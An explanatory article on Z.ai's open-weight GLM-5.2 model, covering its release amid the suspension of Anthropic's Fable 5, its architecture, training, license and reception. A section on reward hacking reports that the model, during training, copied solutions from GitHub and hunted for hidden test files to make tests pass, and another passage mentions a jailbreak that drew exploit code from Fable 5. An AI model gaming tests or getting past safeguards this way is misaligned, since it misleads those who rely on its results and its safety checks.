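# GLM-5.2: Z.ai's open-weight model, its ranking and the dispute over what it showed

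## Z.ai, open-weight models and the week of the release

GLM-5.2 is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write prose and code. The Beijing company Z.ai, known until 2025 as Zhipu AI, opened it to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and released it for anyone to download three days later. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was probably the most capable freely downloadable model at the time. Observers drew broad conclusions from this about how far Chinese AI companies still trail American ones and whether US export controls on chips are working as Washington intends. Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August, so GLM-5.2's scores and rankings date from the summer of 2026.

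### What an open-weight coding model is

A language model takes in and puts out text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. Inside, it consists of billions of numbers, its parameters or weights, and training is the long and costly process of setting them. Whoever holds the numbers holds the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access over the internet, which makes those models closed. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the numbers, so that anyone with large enough machines can run it, alter it and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. The data and code that went into training may still be secret. (Z.ai says "open-source", which strictly promises more than weights.)

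Because the weights are open, CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without sending any requests to Z.ai. Its staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran it on CAISI's cloud servers. Other companies can also run the model and charge for access. A day after the weights came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison counted nine providers already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

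Most of the excitement about GLM-5.2 concerned its work as a coding agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Suppose the customers of an online shop complain that a discount code takes the money off twice, and a developer types the complaint into the agent. The model searches the shop's source code for the word "discount", reads two files that the search finds, proposes a change to one of them and runs the shop's automatic tests. One test fails because the same code also calculates refunds. The model uses the error message to revise its change, then runs the tests again. The developer receives a short explanation and a list of altered lines to approve or reject.

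The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, searches, opens files, runs tests and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code is a well-known harness. Those results and the model's own notes must fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GLM-5.1 had a window of 200,000 tokens, and GLM-5.2 has one of a million. The discount bug would fit easily into either. A job that runs for hours across hundreds of files may not, and then the harness must drop or condense earlier material, which could make the model lose track of the task. Z.ai's page for the model on the code-sharing site GitHub, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, presents the larger window as the foundation for this kind of "long-horizon" work.

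### From custom installations to a coding subscription

Z.ai's founders, Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, met in the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Tang had built AMiner, a search engine for academic papers. They started the company in June 2019, according to Caixin Global (2026). Tang is its chief scientist, Zhang its chief executive and Liu its chairman. After OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, they staked the company on large models. They took part in Wudao 2.0, a Chinese project that reached 1.75 trillion parameters, but found training on that scale too slow and expensive and went back to smaller models of their own. CAISI dates the first of the GLM series to March 2021. Late that year the company changed course again and set out to build a model of more than 100 billion parameters, buying used graphics processors from game developers to keep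 the cost down. Z.ai released the result, GLM-130B, in August 2022 and published its weights, as it did with GLM-5.2.

In its first years, Z.ai earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, for companies and public bodies that wanted to keep their data in-house or have a system tailored to their field. This on-premises work brought in 84.5% of revenue in 2024. A May 2025 contract for city projects in Hangzhou was worth 61 million yuan.

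Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model with free weights. The Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that R1 took many of Z.ai's customers. The commercial logic is plain enough, since a client who can download a comparable model for nothing has less reason to pay for a licence and may need only a contractor to install it. (In the same month the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, the register of organisations to which American technology may not go without a licence.)

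The company's accounts only partly fit that story. On-premises revenue doubled in 2025, from 264 million yuan to 534 million, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Z.ai issued under the corporate name it then used. Gross margin on that work fell from 66.0% to 48.8%, which the company said was because it had to put more resources into delivery to meet customers' needs. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the company could no longer charge much for the model and earned its money mainly from the labour around it. But the figures cover revenue, not the number of clients, so they can't show how many left.

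Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's turn to coding. The first is that a model improves fastest where something can check its work, and code "either runs or it does not". In the company's scheme, that check separates coding from chat, and the next step, from writing code to acting as an agent, requires long-range planning and the ability to recover from mistakes. The second reason is commercial. A client who buys an installation pays once, while a developer with a coding agent uses tokens all day and pays for them as they go.

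The company released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and adopted the name Z.ai abroad the same month. GLM-4.6, which mainly improved coding, followed in September, and GLM-4.7 in December. During the year Z.ai also launched the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription that lets developers use its models inside a coding agent. By the time of the annual results, the plan had more than 242,000 paying developers. On 8 January 2026 the company listed in Hong Kong, before any other major Chinese developer of language models. It released GLM-5 on 12 February. That month demand exceeded the computing power Z.ai could obtain, users complained, and the company restricted new sign-ups. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 to subscribers in late March and to everyone on 7 April.

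Z.ai's interim results say that the company "proactively scaled back" on-premises licensing, while 36Kr reports that customers moved away from it first. Both accounts may be true. On-premises work fell from 73.7% of revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, mostly because other revenue grew. Compared with the first half of 2025, revenue outside the cloud platform fell from about 162 million yuan to 129 million, while sales through the platform rose from 29 million to 825 million. Nearly all of the first half of 2026 came before GLM-5.2's release, so Z.ai's income already depended on developers continuing to pay for tokens when the model came out.

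### The release and the shutdown of Fable 5

The American company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that week, on Tuesday 9 June. Both share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems.

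At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

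The government cited national security. The letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials learned of the Amazon report and acted on it.

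Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. On 12 June it argued that the technique was narrow, that the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that recalling models over one such finding would stop every leading company from releasing anything. After two weeks of testing, it added that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order took away a model over something that many available models could do. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's public explanation, in a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), was that the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with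 US interests, which does not answer Anthropic's technical argument.

The directive reached Anthropic early on Saturday 13 June, Beijing time. Later that day Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its Coding Plan subscribers, without publishing benchmark scores. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, set the two events side by side. Z.ai cannot have built the model in response to an order a few hours old, and it had also given GLM-5.1 to subscribers first. The news from Washington may still have influenced the choice of day, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

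For three days, people outside the company could judge the model only by subscribers' impressions. The company's shares still soared on Monday 15 June, before the open release, as Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. On Tuesday 16 June, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT license, a short and very permissive software license, along with its benchmark scores. It also opened the API, which lets other companies' programs use the model for a fee. It was already 17 June in Beijing, which is the date given in Chinese reports such as GMT8 Press' *Global large model "New Three Musketeers" pattern* (2026).

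Fable 5's absence also affected how GLM-5.2 was received. Code Arena, where people compare models' coding work without knowing which model did it, ranked GLM-5.2 second for building web pages, behind Fable 5. Willison reported it that way, while GMT8 Press put GLM-5.2 first among "globally available models". Both statements were correct on 17 June, but the second was true only because Fable 5 was not globally available then, and it would have been false a week earlier or three weeks later.

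Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* overstated the effect of the shutdown. It said that within a week of the release, the most capable model that many users outside the United States could legally use was a free download from a blacklisted company. But Anthropic had withdrawn only two models. Claude Opus 4.8 was still on sale, and by the article's own figures it beat GLM-5.2 on a test of command-line work, by 85.0 to 81.0, and on a test of long office projects. The claim could be true only for people in places that Anthropic and OpenAI did not serve.

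There was also confusion about when Fable 5 came back. At least one outlet reported its return on 18 June and had to withdraw the story. According to the corrected version, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026), both models were still offline on 22 June. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, as DW also reported, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on Wednesday 1 July.

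Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for nearly three weeks, including the first fifteen days that GLM-5.2 was free to download. Users who tried both in July were also comparing GLM-5.2 with a slightly changed Fable 5. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging than before, and those were passed to Opus 4.8.

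## How GLM-5.2 is built and what its license allows

GLM-5.2 keeps most of the design of GLM-5, which Z.ai and Tsinghua University described in the technical report *GLM-5* (2026). Z.ai changed how the model searches a long context, sped up its output and trained it further on long coding jobs. The successor, GLM-5.3, has the same base model, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so the architecture described below applies to both.

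### Experts, and why the parameter counts differ

A model of this type represents each token as a list of numbers, 6,144 of them in GLM-5.2, and updates that list layer by layer. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. GLM-5.2 has 78 such layers. (The text of the *GLM-5* report gives 80, but its table of dimensions comes to 78, plus one extra layer for drafting tokens, and so does GLM-5.2's published configuration file.)

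In the first three layers, all tokens go through the same feed-forward network. The other 75 layers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Each of these layers has its own small router and its own 256 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The router compares the 6,144 numbers that represent the token with a learned pattern for each of the 256 experts, gives every expert a score between 0 and 1, and sends the token to the eight it ranks highest. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and then adds the output of the shared expert.

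Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as tax or Python, despite their name. Training the routers and experts determines how work is divided among the experts, and that division need not match any human category.

Nine of a layer's 257 experts therefore process each token. Since the experts hold nearly all of the model's parameters, most of the model is idle for any given token. The table shows where the parameters are, calculated from the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists from the configuration file.

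| Part of the model | Parameters stored | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 75 layers | 727.6 billion | 25.5 billion |
| Attention, routers and the first three feed-forward networks | 13.9 billion | 13.9 billion |
| Tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | 1.9 billion | about 1 billion |
| Main model | 743.4 billion | about 40 billion |
| Extra layer for drafting tokens | 10.0 billion | not counted |
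| Everything in the download | 753.3 billion | |

The table also shows why sources disagree about the model's size. Hugging Face counts every number in the files, which gives 753 billion. Z.ai and the testing company Artificial Analysis give 744 billion, which is the main model without the drafting layer. The main model is actually slightly under 744 billion. Judging from the arithmetic, Z.ai probably kept the rounded figure from GLM-5, which had about half a billion more parameters in its attention layers and a main model of 743.9 billion. A table caption in the *GLM-5* report says the count includes the drafting layer but not the conversion tables. That would give about 752 billion, so the caption is probably wrong.

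The design lets a developer make a model much larger without needing much more computation for each token. From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5, Z.ai increased the total from 355 to 744 billion parameters, but active parameters rose only from 32 to 40 billion. The design doesn't save memory, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token, so the machine running it has to keep all of them in memory.

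### Finding the relevant tokens in a long context

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text doubles the work for each token and quadruples the work for the whole text. At a million tokens, the amount of computation becomes prohibitive.

GLM-5 and its successors use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A lightweight component, the indexer, scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. For example, when the model writes a line that calls a refund function, the indexer should pick out the function's definition, even if it is 600,000 tokens back, and leave out most of the test logs in between. With a full context window, the main attention step uses about one in 500 of the earlier tokens.

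*LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long contexts, gives the formula for the score. For the current token t and an earlier token s, it is

score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ), with j running from 1 to 32.

Here kₛ is a list of 128 numbers that describes the earlier token, and each qⱼ is a list of the same length that describes information that might be relevant to the current token. Their dot product qⱼ · kₛ is large when the two match. The indexer makes 32 such comparisons, sets negative results to zero, multiplies each result by a weight wⱼ that depends on the current token, and adds them up.

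Z.ai added sparse attention to GLM-5 late in training. It first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to predict which tokens full attention would weight most. It then trained the whole model on 20 billion tokens with sparse attention switched on, compared with the 943.7 billion that DeepSeek used. The indexer can still reach any earlier token, and the *GLM-5* report therefore calls the method "lossless by construction". That claim is too strong, because the indexer can fail to select a token that matters, and the layer then works without it. In the report's comparison at 128,000 tokens, the base model's score with sparse attention rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on SQuAD, a reading test, but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining facts from different passages. These results are consistent with little loss of quality at that length, but they don't show how well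 the method works at a million tokens.

### IndexShare

The indexer still has to score every earlier token. Each comparison takes little compute, but GLM-5 repeats all of them in each of its 78 layers, and in very long contexts this step takes up most of the compute.

Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua and Z.ai, found in *IndexCache* that much of this work is redundant. In a 30-billion-parameter model with sparse attention, neighbouring layers shared 70–100% of the tokens they selected. The researchers therefore let most layers reuse the list from an earlier layer. Keeping only a quarter of the indexers cut the time to read a 200,000-token input from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and raised output for a single user from 58 to 86 tokens per second. At 10,000 tokens, the reading time fell only from 0.57 to 0.45 seconds.

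When Bai and colleagues kept only every fourth indexer in a finished model, quality fell noticeably, because some layers depend much more on their own selection than others do. They found two remedies. One is to search for the layers that can best do without an indexer. The other is to train each remaining indexer to produce a compromise that serves all the layers that share its list.

GLM-5.2's version is called IndexShare. One layer runs an indexer, and the next three reuse its list of 2,048 tokens. The first layers include a few exceptions to this pattern, and *LongStraw* reports that 21 layers run an indexer and 57 reuse a list. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka stresses that the layers share only the list. Each layer still computes its own weights for the tokens and the information it draws from them. Z.ai introduced the sharing during training, on sequences of 128,000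 tokens, so the indexers could adapt to it.

According to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, IndexShare cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of a million tokens. Z.ai's figure implies something about the older design. Let x be the share of the computation that the indexers used to take. If the whole saving comes from running them a quarter as often, then

(1 − x) + x/4 = 1/2.9,

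which gives x ≈ 0.87. So the indexers had been taking about 87% of the computation at that length. This is an inference, not a figure from Z.ai, but the model's dimensions support it. For one new token at the end of a full context, 78 indexers with 32 comparisons of 128 numbers each need about 670 billion additions and multiplications. The 40 billion active parameters need about 80 billion, and the main attention step adds some 10 to 20 billion, depending on the implementation. That again puts the indexers' share at 87% or 88%.

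By the same estimate, the saving is smaller at shorter lengths. At 200,000 tokens, the limit of GLM-5.1, sharing would cut the computation by a factor of about 1.8. At 20,000 tokens, which is more than enough for the discount bug, it would save less than a tenth. Even with sharing, the indexers would account for well over half of the computation at a million tokens.

The speedup is smaller than the 2.9-fold cut in computation, because indexer operations already take less time than others and a server also spends time moving data. Raschka also points out that IndexShare doesn't proportionally shrink the cache, which stores the information about earlier tokens that the attention steps use. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, keeping a quarter of the indexers made reading at most 1.82 times faster and writing 1.48 times faster, though on a smaller model and with text a fifth as long.

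Reusing the list may also reduce quality. The October paper *LatentIndex* (2026) compared plain reuse with a method that shares part of the indexer's work but lets each layer make its own selection. In tests on GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, plain reuse captured less of what full attention would have used, especially in long contexts. However, those models had not been trained with sharing, and Bai and colleagues had also seen damage in that situation. GLM-5.2 was trained with sharing, and how much quality it loses, if any, is still unknown.

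Z.ai also had to adjust how the model keeps track of position. GLM models mark a token's place in the text by rotating parts of the list of numbers that represents it, some quickly and some slowly, like the hands of a clock. Z.ai raised the setting that controls the slowest rotations from 1 million to 8 million, according to SemiAnalysis. This makes those rotations slower, so they take longer to repeat, which helps the model tell distant positions apart.

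### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token requires fetching billions of parameters from memory. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per fetch. A small draft model quickly proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single pass. If the text so far is "return total", the draft might be "- discount" followed by a line break and a closing bracket. The full model accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one that fails the check and replaces that one with its own. The draft model then continues from there. The method works well for code because much of it is predictable.

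In GLM-5.2, the extra layer from the parameter table does the drafting. In Z.ai's tests, the average number of tokens accepted per check rose from 4.56 to 5.47, or 20%. According to SemiAnalysis, the average first rose to 5.10 when the draft layer computed its list of relevant tokens only once per draft and reused it, along with the cache, for the later tokens. Rejection sampling, a different acceptance rule, then raised it to 5.29, and a new training objective raised it to 5.47. Z.ai added each change on top of the previous ones, so the figures don't show what each would have achieved alone.

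In standard rejection sampling, if the draft layer gives a token a probability of 60% and the full model gives it 45%, the full model accepts it with a probability of 45/60, or 75%. If the full model rates the token at least as likely as the draft layer did, it always accepts. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in a way that exactly corrects for the draft's errors, so the text has the same statistics as text generated without a draft. The overall chance of acceptance is one minus the total variation distance, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Z.ai's new training objective directly reduces that distance.

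A longer accepted draft speeds up the model's output but doesn't improve its quality. Output would be 20% faster if each round of drafting and checking took as long as before.

### Text input and thinking effort

GLM-5.2 reads and writes only text, so a developer can't show it a screenshot of a broken page, only the code or a description. It can take in up to a million tokens and write up to 128,000. Z.ai has separate models for images, but the latest, GLM-5V-Turbo, isn't open-weight. Willison had assumed that image input was essential for building good web pages and was impressed by how well GLM-5.2 did without it.

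The model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Users can choose between two levels of effort, High and Max, or switch the reasoning off. Max is the default. According to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, any effort setting other than "high" also gives Max, so a developer who types "low" to save tokens gets the longest reasoning available. In Z.ai's own coding chart, as described in The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, Max performs slightly better than High but uses far more tokens.

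In agent work, the model also reasons before each use of a tool. In coding sessions, GLM-5 already kept this reasoning from one turn to the next, so it did not have to work out again why it had rejected an approach. The saved reasoning takes up room in the context window, which is another reason for Z.ai to have enlarged it.

### What is known about the training

Most of the public information concerns GLM-5. Z.ai trained the GLM-5 base model on 28.5 trillion tokens, about 27 trillion of them in general pre-training on web pages, code, mathematics and science. In a further phase, it lengthened the training texts in three stages, to 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. This phase included about 10 million examples that paired a reported software problem with the code change that addressed it, which is close to the work a coding agent does.

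Z.ai then trained the model on worked examples, and afterwards with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For this, Z.ai built more than 10,000 software environments from real projects in nine programming languages, each with automatic tests that check whether an attempt succeeded. For mathematics and science, the company chose problems that its earlier GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Using another company's model to pick problems is different from distillation, which means training on that model's answers.

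Reinforcement learning is awkward for agent tasks because one attempt may take minutes and another hours. If the system waits for the slowest attempt, processors sit idle. Z.ai's training framework, slime, lets one group of processors produce attempts continuously while another updates the model. A long attempt may therefore begin under one version of the model and end under a later one. Z.ai discards attempts that started too many versions ago and ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them.

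The indexer picks the 2,048 best tokens, and some fast software for doing this can return slightly different selections for the same input. According to the *GLM-5* report, performance with such software collapsed within a few steps of reinforcement learning, so Z.ai switched to a slower routine that always gives the same result. Z.ai also stopped updating the indexer during reinforcement learning.

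For GLM-5.2, Z.ai changed how it scores the model's attempts at tasks during training. Earlier GLM models learned by Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. If 8 of 32 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a pass counts as about 1.7 standard deviations better than average and a failure as about 0.6 worse. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team had to divide single attempts at very long jobs into pieces, which made such averages hard to compute. Z.ai went back to an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, in which a second model, the critic, estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed. If the critic expected a 30% chance of success and the attempt passes, the model gets credit for the other 70%. This method doesn't need a comparison group, but it depends on the critic's estimates being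 accurate.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method of this kind that uses one attempt per task and a better-trained critic. SemiAnalysis lists the method among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

NVIDIA's model page, *GLM-5.2*, lists the size, collection, labelling and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed". It also states that Z.ai developed the model from GLM-5.1. The 28.5 trillion tokens are therefore where GLM-5.2 started, and nobody outside the company can say how much data Z.ai added or where it came from. Z.ai's pages for GLM-5.2 refer readers to the GLM-5 report, which appeared four months before the model. There is a separate dispute over the hardware.

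### Reward hacking

Z.ai was more open about reward hacking. In coding tasks the reward usually depends on whether the tests pass, and a model that reward hacks makes them pass without solving the problem. According to The Decoder, which drew on Z.ai's release post, GLM-5.2 did this more often during training than GLM-5.1 had. It downloaded finished solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden evaluation files. Sometimes it chained commands to find the secret test cases and then feed them into its solution.

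Such a shortcut harms the training as well as the individual result, because training reinforces whatever led to a reward. Each time the model is rewarded for copying an answer, it becomes more likely to copy again and learns nothing about programming.

Z.ai responded with a two-stage check. Simple rules flag suspicious actions, such as a download from a code-sharing site. A separate language model then judges whether the flagged action is a way to avoid solving the task, since programmers also download things for good reasons. If it is, the system blocks that action and returns dummy data. Z.ai lets the attempt continue because aborting many attempts would make the training unstable.

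As described, the check removes the reward for cheating, which should stop training from encouraging it, at least where the rules catch it. The finished model may still have the tendency, and Z.ai evidently didn't assume otherwise. According to the benchmark notes in *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the page for the compressed version, Z.ai again used rules and a judging model to stop unauthorised downloads on one test, NL2Repo, and ran others without internet access. These are sensible precautions for testing any model, but a company that runs GLM-5.2 as an agent on its own code may have no such filter, and would do well to check how the agent got the tests to pass.

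The increase could have come both from greater capability, which helps an agent find more ways to cheat, and from longer tasks, which give it more time to look for them. Comparing Z.ai with other companies on this point is unfair because its disclosure is unusual, and a developer that publishes nothing about reward hacking may have just as much of it.

### How much memory it needs

The published weights use two bytes per parameter, so the 753 billion parameters take up 1.51 terabytes, which matches the download size Willison gave. Z.ai also publishes a version in FP8, a format that uses one byte per parameter. That version takes up about 750 gigabytes (GB), still far more than the 16 or 32 GB of memory in a typical laptop.

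The FP8 version is probably the one most people have used. CAISI assessed this version because Z.ai seems to serve it to customers. To check that the rounding did little harm, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's tests, one in science and one in competition mathematics, and reproduced the published results. Both tests consist of short, self-contained questions, so they are weaker evidence of how rounding affects jobs with hundreds of steps.

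*GLM-5.2-FP8* lists three suitable Dell servers, each with eight processors. The one with NVIDIA's H200 chips has about 1,130 GB of processor memory. The FP8 weights fit and leave about 375 GB free, but the full-precision weights don't fit. The free space has to hold the cache, in which each of GLM-5.2's 78 layers stores 576 numbers for every token it has read. At two bytes per number, a full context of a million tokens takes about 94 GB. By this estimate, the server has room for perhaps three contexts of that length at once, or about twice as many if it stores the cache at one byte per number.

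Unsloth, a company that prepares open models for smaller machines, has compressed the model much further, to 238 GB in its "2-bit" version. Exactly two bits per parameter would take 188 GB. The version averages about 2.5 bits because the parts of the model that tolerate rounding less well keep more precision. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2 GGUF Benchmarks!* reports 82% "top-1" accuracy for this version and 76% for a slightly smaller "1-bit" version. Top-1 accuracy normally measures how often the compressed model's most likely next token is the same as the original's. Unsloth calls its 4-bit and 5-bit versions "generally lossless".

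If that reading of the measure is right, the 2-bit model's top choice of token differs from the full model's almost one time in five. Many of those differences will be harmless, such as another name for a variable, but a job of many thousands of tokens has many chances for a harmful one. An agreement rate doesn't measure how often a finished program works, so we can't assume that the full model's test scores apply to the small versions.

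Unsloth reports that its 1-bit version of GLM-5.2, the smallest, wrote about 21.6 tokens per second on a Mac Studio desktop with 256 GB of memory. The company also gave that version, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same prompt once and compared the results. The test shows that the 1-bit version can produce something usable, but one attempt is not enough to show how reliably it does so.

### What the MIT license permits

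The MIT license lets anyone use, copy, change, publish, distribute and sell the licensed material, free of charge. The only condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the license text. The material comes without a warranty, and the authors accept no liability.

A bank may therefore install GLM-5.2 on its own servers, train it further on its own code and keep the result secret. A cloud company may sell access to it without paying Z.ai. A competitor may build a product on it under another name, as long as it includes the notice with any copies of the weights. Unlike the terms of some other open-weight models, the MIT license does not list forbidden uses or require companies to ask for permission once they exceed a certain number of users or amount of revenue. Z.ai advertises that there are no regional limits.

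The license covers only what Z.ai chose to publish and doesn't require the company to release the training data or the record of how it made the model. Outsiders can run GLM-5.2, measure it and retrain it with tools such as slime, a framework Z.ai has also published. They can't rebuild the model from scratch or search the training data for copyrighted books, private information or the answers to benchmark questions. The license also disclaims warranties, so a company worried about the origin of the data gets no assurance from Z.ai and no promise to cover its legal costs.

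The license also doesn't include any service. Users have to handle updates, security fixes and hardware themselves, or use a hosting company that sets its own conditions. NVIDIA, for instance, applies its own terms to its trial service and its Open Model Agreement to use of the model, and mentions the MIT license only as additional information. Someone who downloads the weights from Z.ai's Hugging Face page has to comply only with the MIT license and any laws that apply to using the model.

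## What observers concluded from the release

Most people who wrote about GLM-5.2 in June 2026 agreed that it was the best open-weight model so far, but they disagreed about what that meant for programmers, for the American lead in AI and for anyone who depends on American companies.

### Good enough for daily work

Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who trains open models, made the fullest case that GLM-5.2 had crossed a threshold. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, published on 22 June, he argued that a small improvement can suddenly make a model useful for many new jobs, even if its version number suggests a minor update. He considers benchmarks "half dead" and gives more weight to reports from people who have used a model, and nearly everyone whose judgement he respects had praised GLM-5.2.

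Lambert attributes Anthropic's record revenue growth largely to Claude Code and to Anthropic being the only company with a model that could really do this kind of work. He writes that GLM-5.2 is the first open-weight model that "feels right" as a general agent in a coding harness, and that other credible alternatives will soon follow. He had not taken it for granted that an open model would reach this point, because agents had become so complex and expensive to build. He calls the step a "one way door" for AI progress without explaining the phrase, but presumably means that closed models won't regain their monopoly on this work.

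He tried GLM-5.2 briefly, running it in Claude Code through the hosting company Fireworks to prepare material for a course. The model felt right to him immediately, though the harness sometimes tried to send it images, and he then had to clear the context by hand. He also admits that he was overdue in trying its closest rivals, such as Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.1, which weakens the claim that GLM-5.2 was the first, to the extent that it rests on his own experience.

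Others independently reached the same verdict. After using GLM-5.2 for a day, Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver", Shen reported. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, was "almost shocked" at how well it coded and wrote that "this changes things", according to The American Bazaar. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, told Chen and Soni of Reuters that companies could use the model as it came, without the complex fine-tuning that he sees as a barrier to adopting open models.

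The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that open models will become good enough for more and more jobs only if the jobs stay roughly the same. If programmers start giving agents harder work because the best closed models can do it, a model that was good enough in June may no longer be. He also had trouble finding a niche for GLM-5.2, since other open models do easy tasks for less money and people usually want the best model for hard ones.

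### The comparison with DeepSeek

Many commentators called the release a new "DeepSeek moment", after the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but they meant different things by it. Lambert meant capability. R1 showed that a company with far fewer resources could reproduce the step-by-step reasoning OpenAI had introduced with o1, and he thinks GLM-5.2 did the same for agents. He had made the same comparison for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which impressed him mainly because it showed that a strong open model could come from anywhere in China, but he considers GLM-5.2 a much bigger event.

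R1 also set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, because its low cost contrasted with the huge sums that other companies were spending on data centres. Chen and Soni cite a study by the research organisation RAND, based on web traffic in 135 countries, in which Chinese models' share of use rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after R1's launch. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for the same article, expected developers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 but not to drop OpenAI or Anthropic overnight. He therefore considered it a DeepSeek moment only in a "narrower, developer-centric sense". That seems the most careful use of the phrase. Praise from programmers supports Lambert's version of the comparison, but it is weak evidence of whether companies will switch.

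### The 204 days

Lambert had predicted an "explosion in usage" once an open model worked as well in Claude Code as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, a little under seven months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Many people estimate that Chinese open models trail American closed ones by six to nine months, and this gap was within that range. It surprised Lambert, who had expected the gap to grow because American companies had been adding computing power so quickly.

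The dates are exact, but the calculation assumes that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which is a judgement about how the two feel to use. If GLM-5.2 was as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, the lag was roughly two months. Fable 5 came out a week before GLM-5.2's weights, and if GLM-5.2 had not matched it, the lag behind the best model was still unknown in June. Release dates also leave out models that companies on either side had built but not released. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, warned in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese companies might well have very good models in private.

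### Has China caught up?

The best-known claim of parity came from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, who still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. On the All-In podcast in late June, he said that China now had an open-weight model "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". He put it "just a tick below Opus 4.8" and level with GPT-5.5. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, judged GLM-5.2 at least as good as both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs wrote that China's open models had "quietly caught up", as Durden reported in *China's GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model Challenges US AI Frontier, Analysts Say*.

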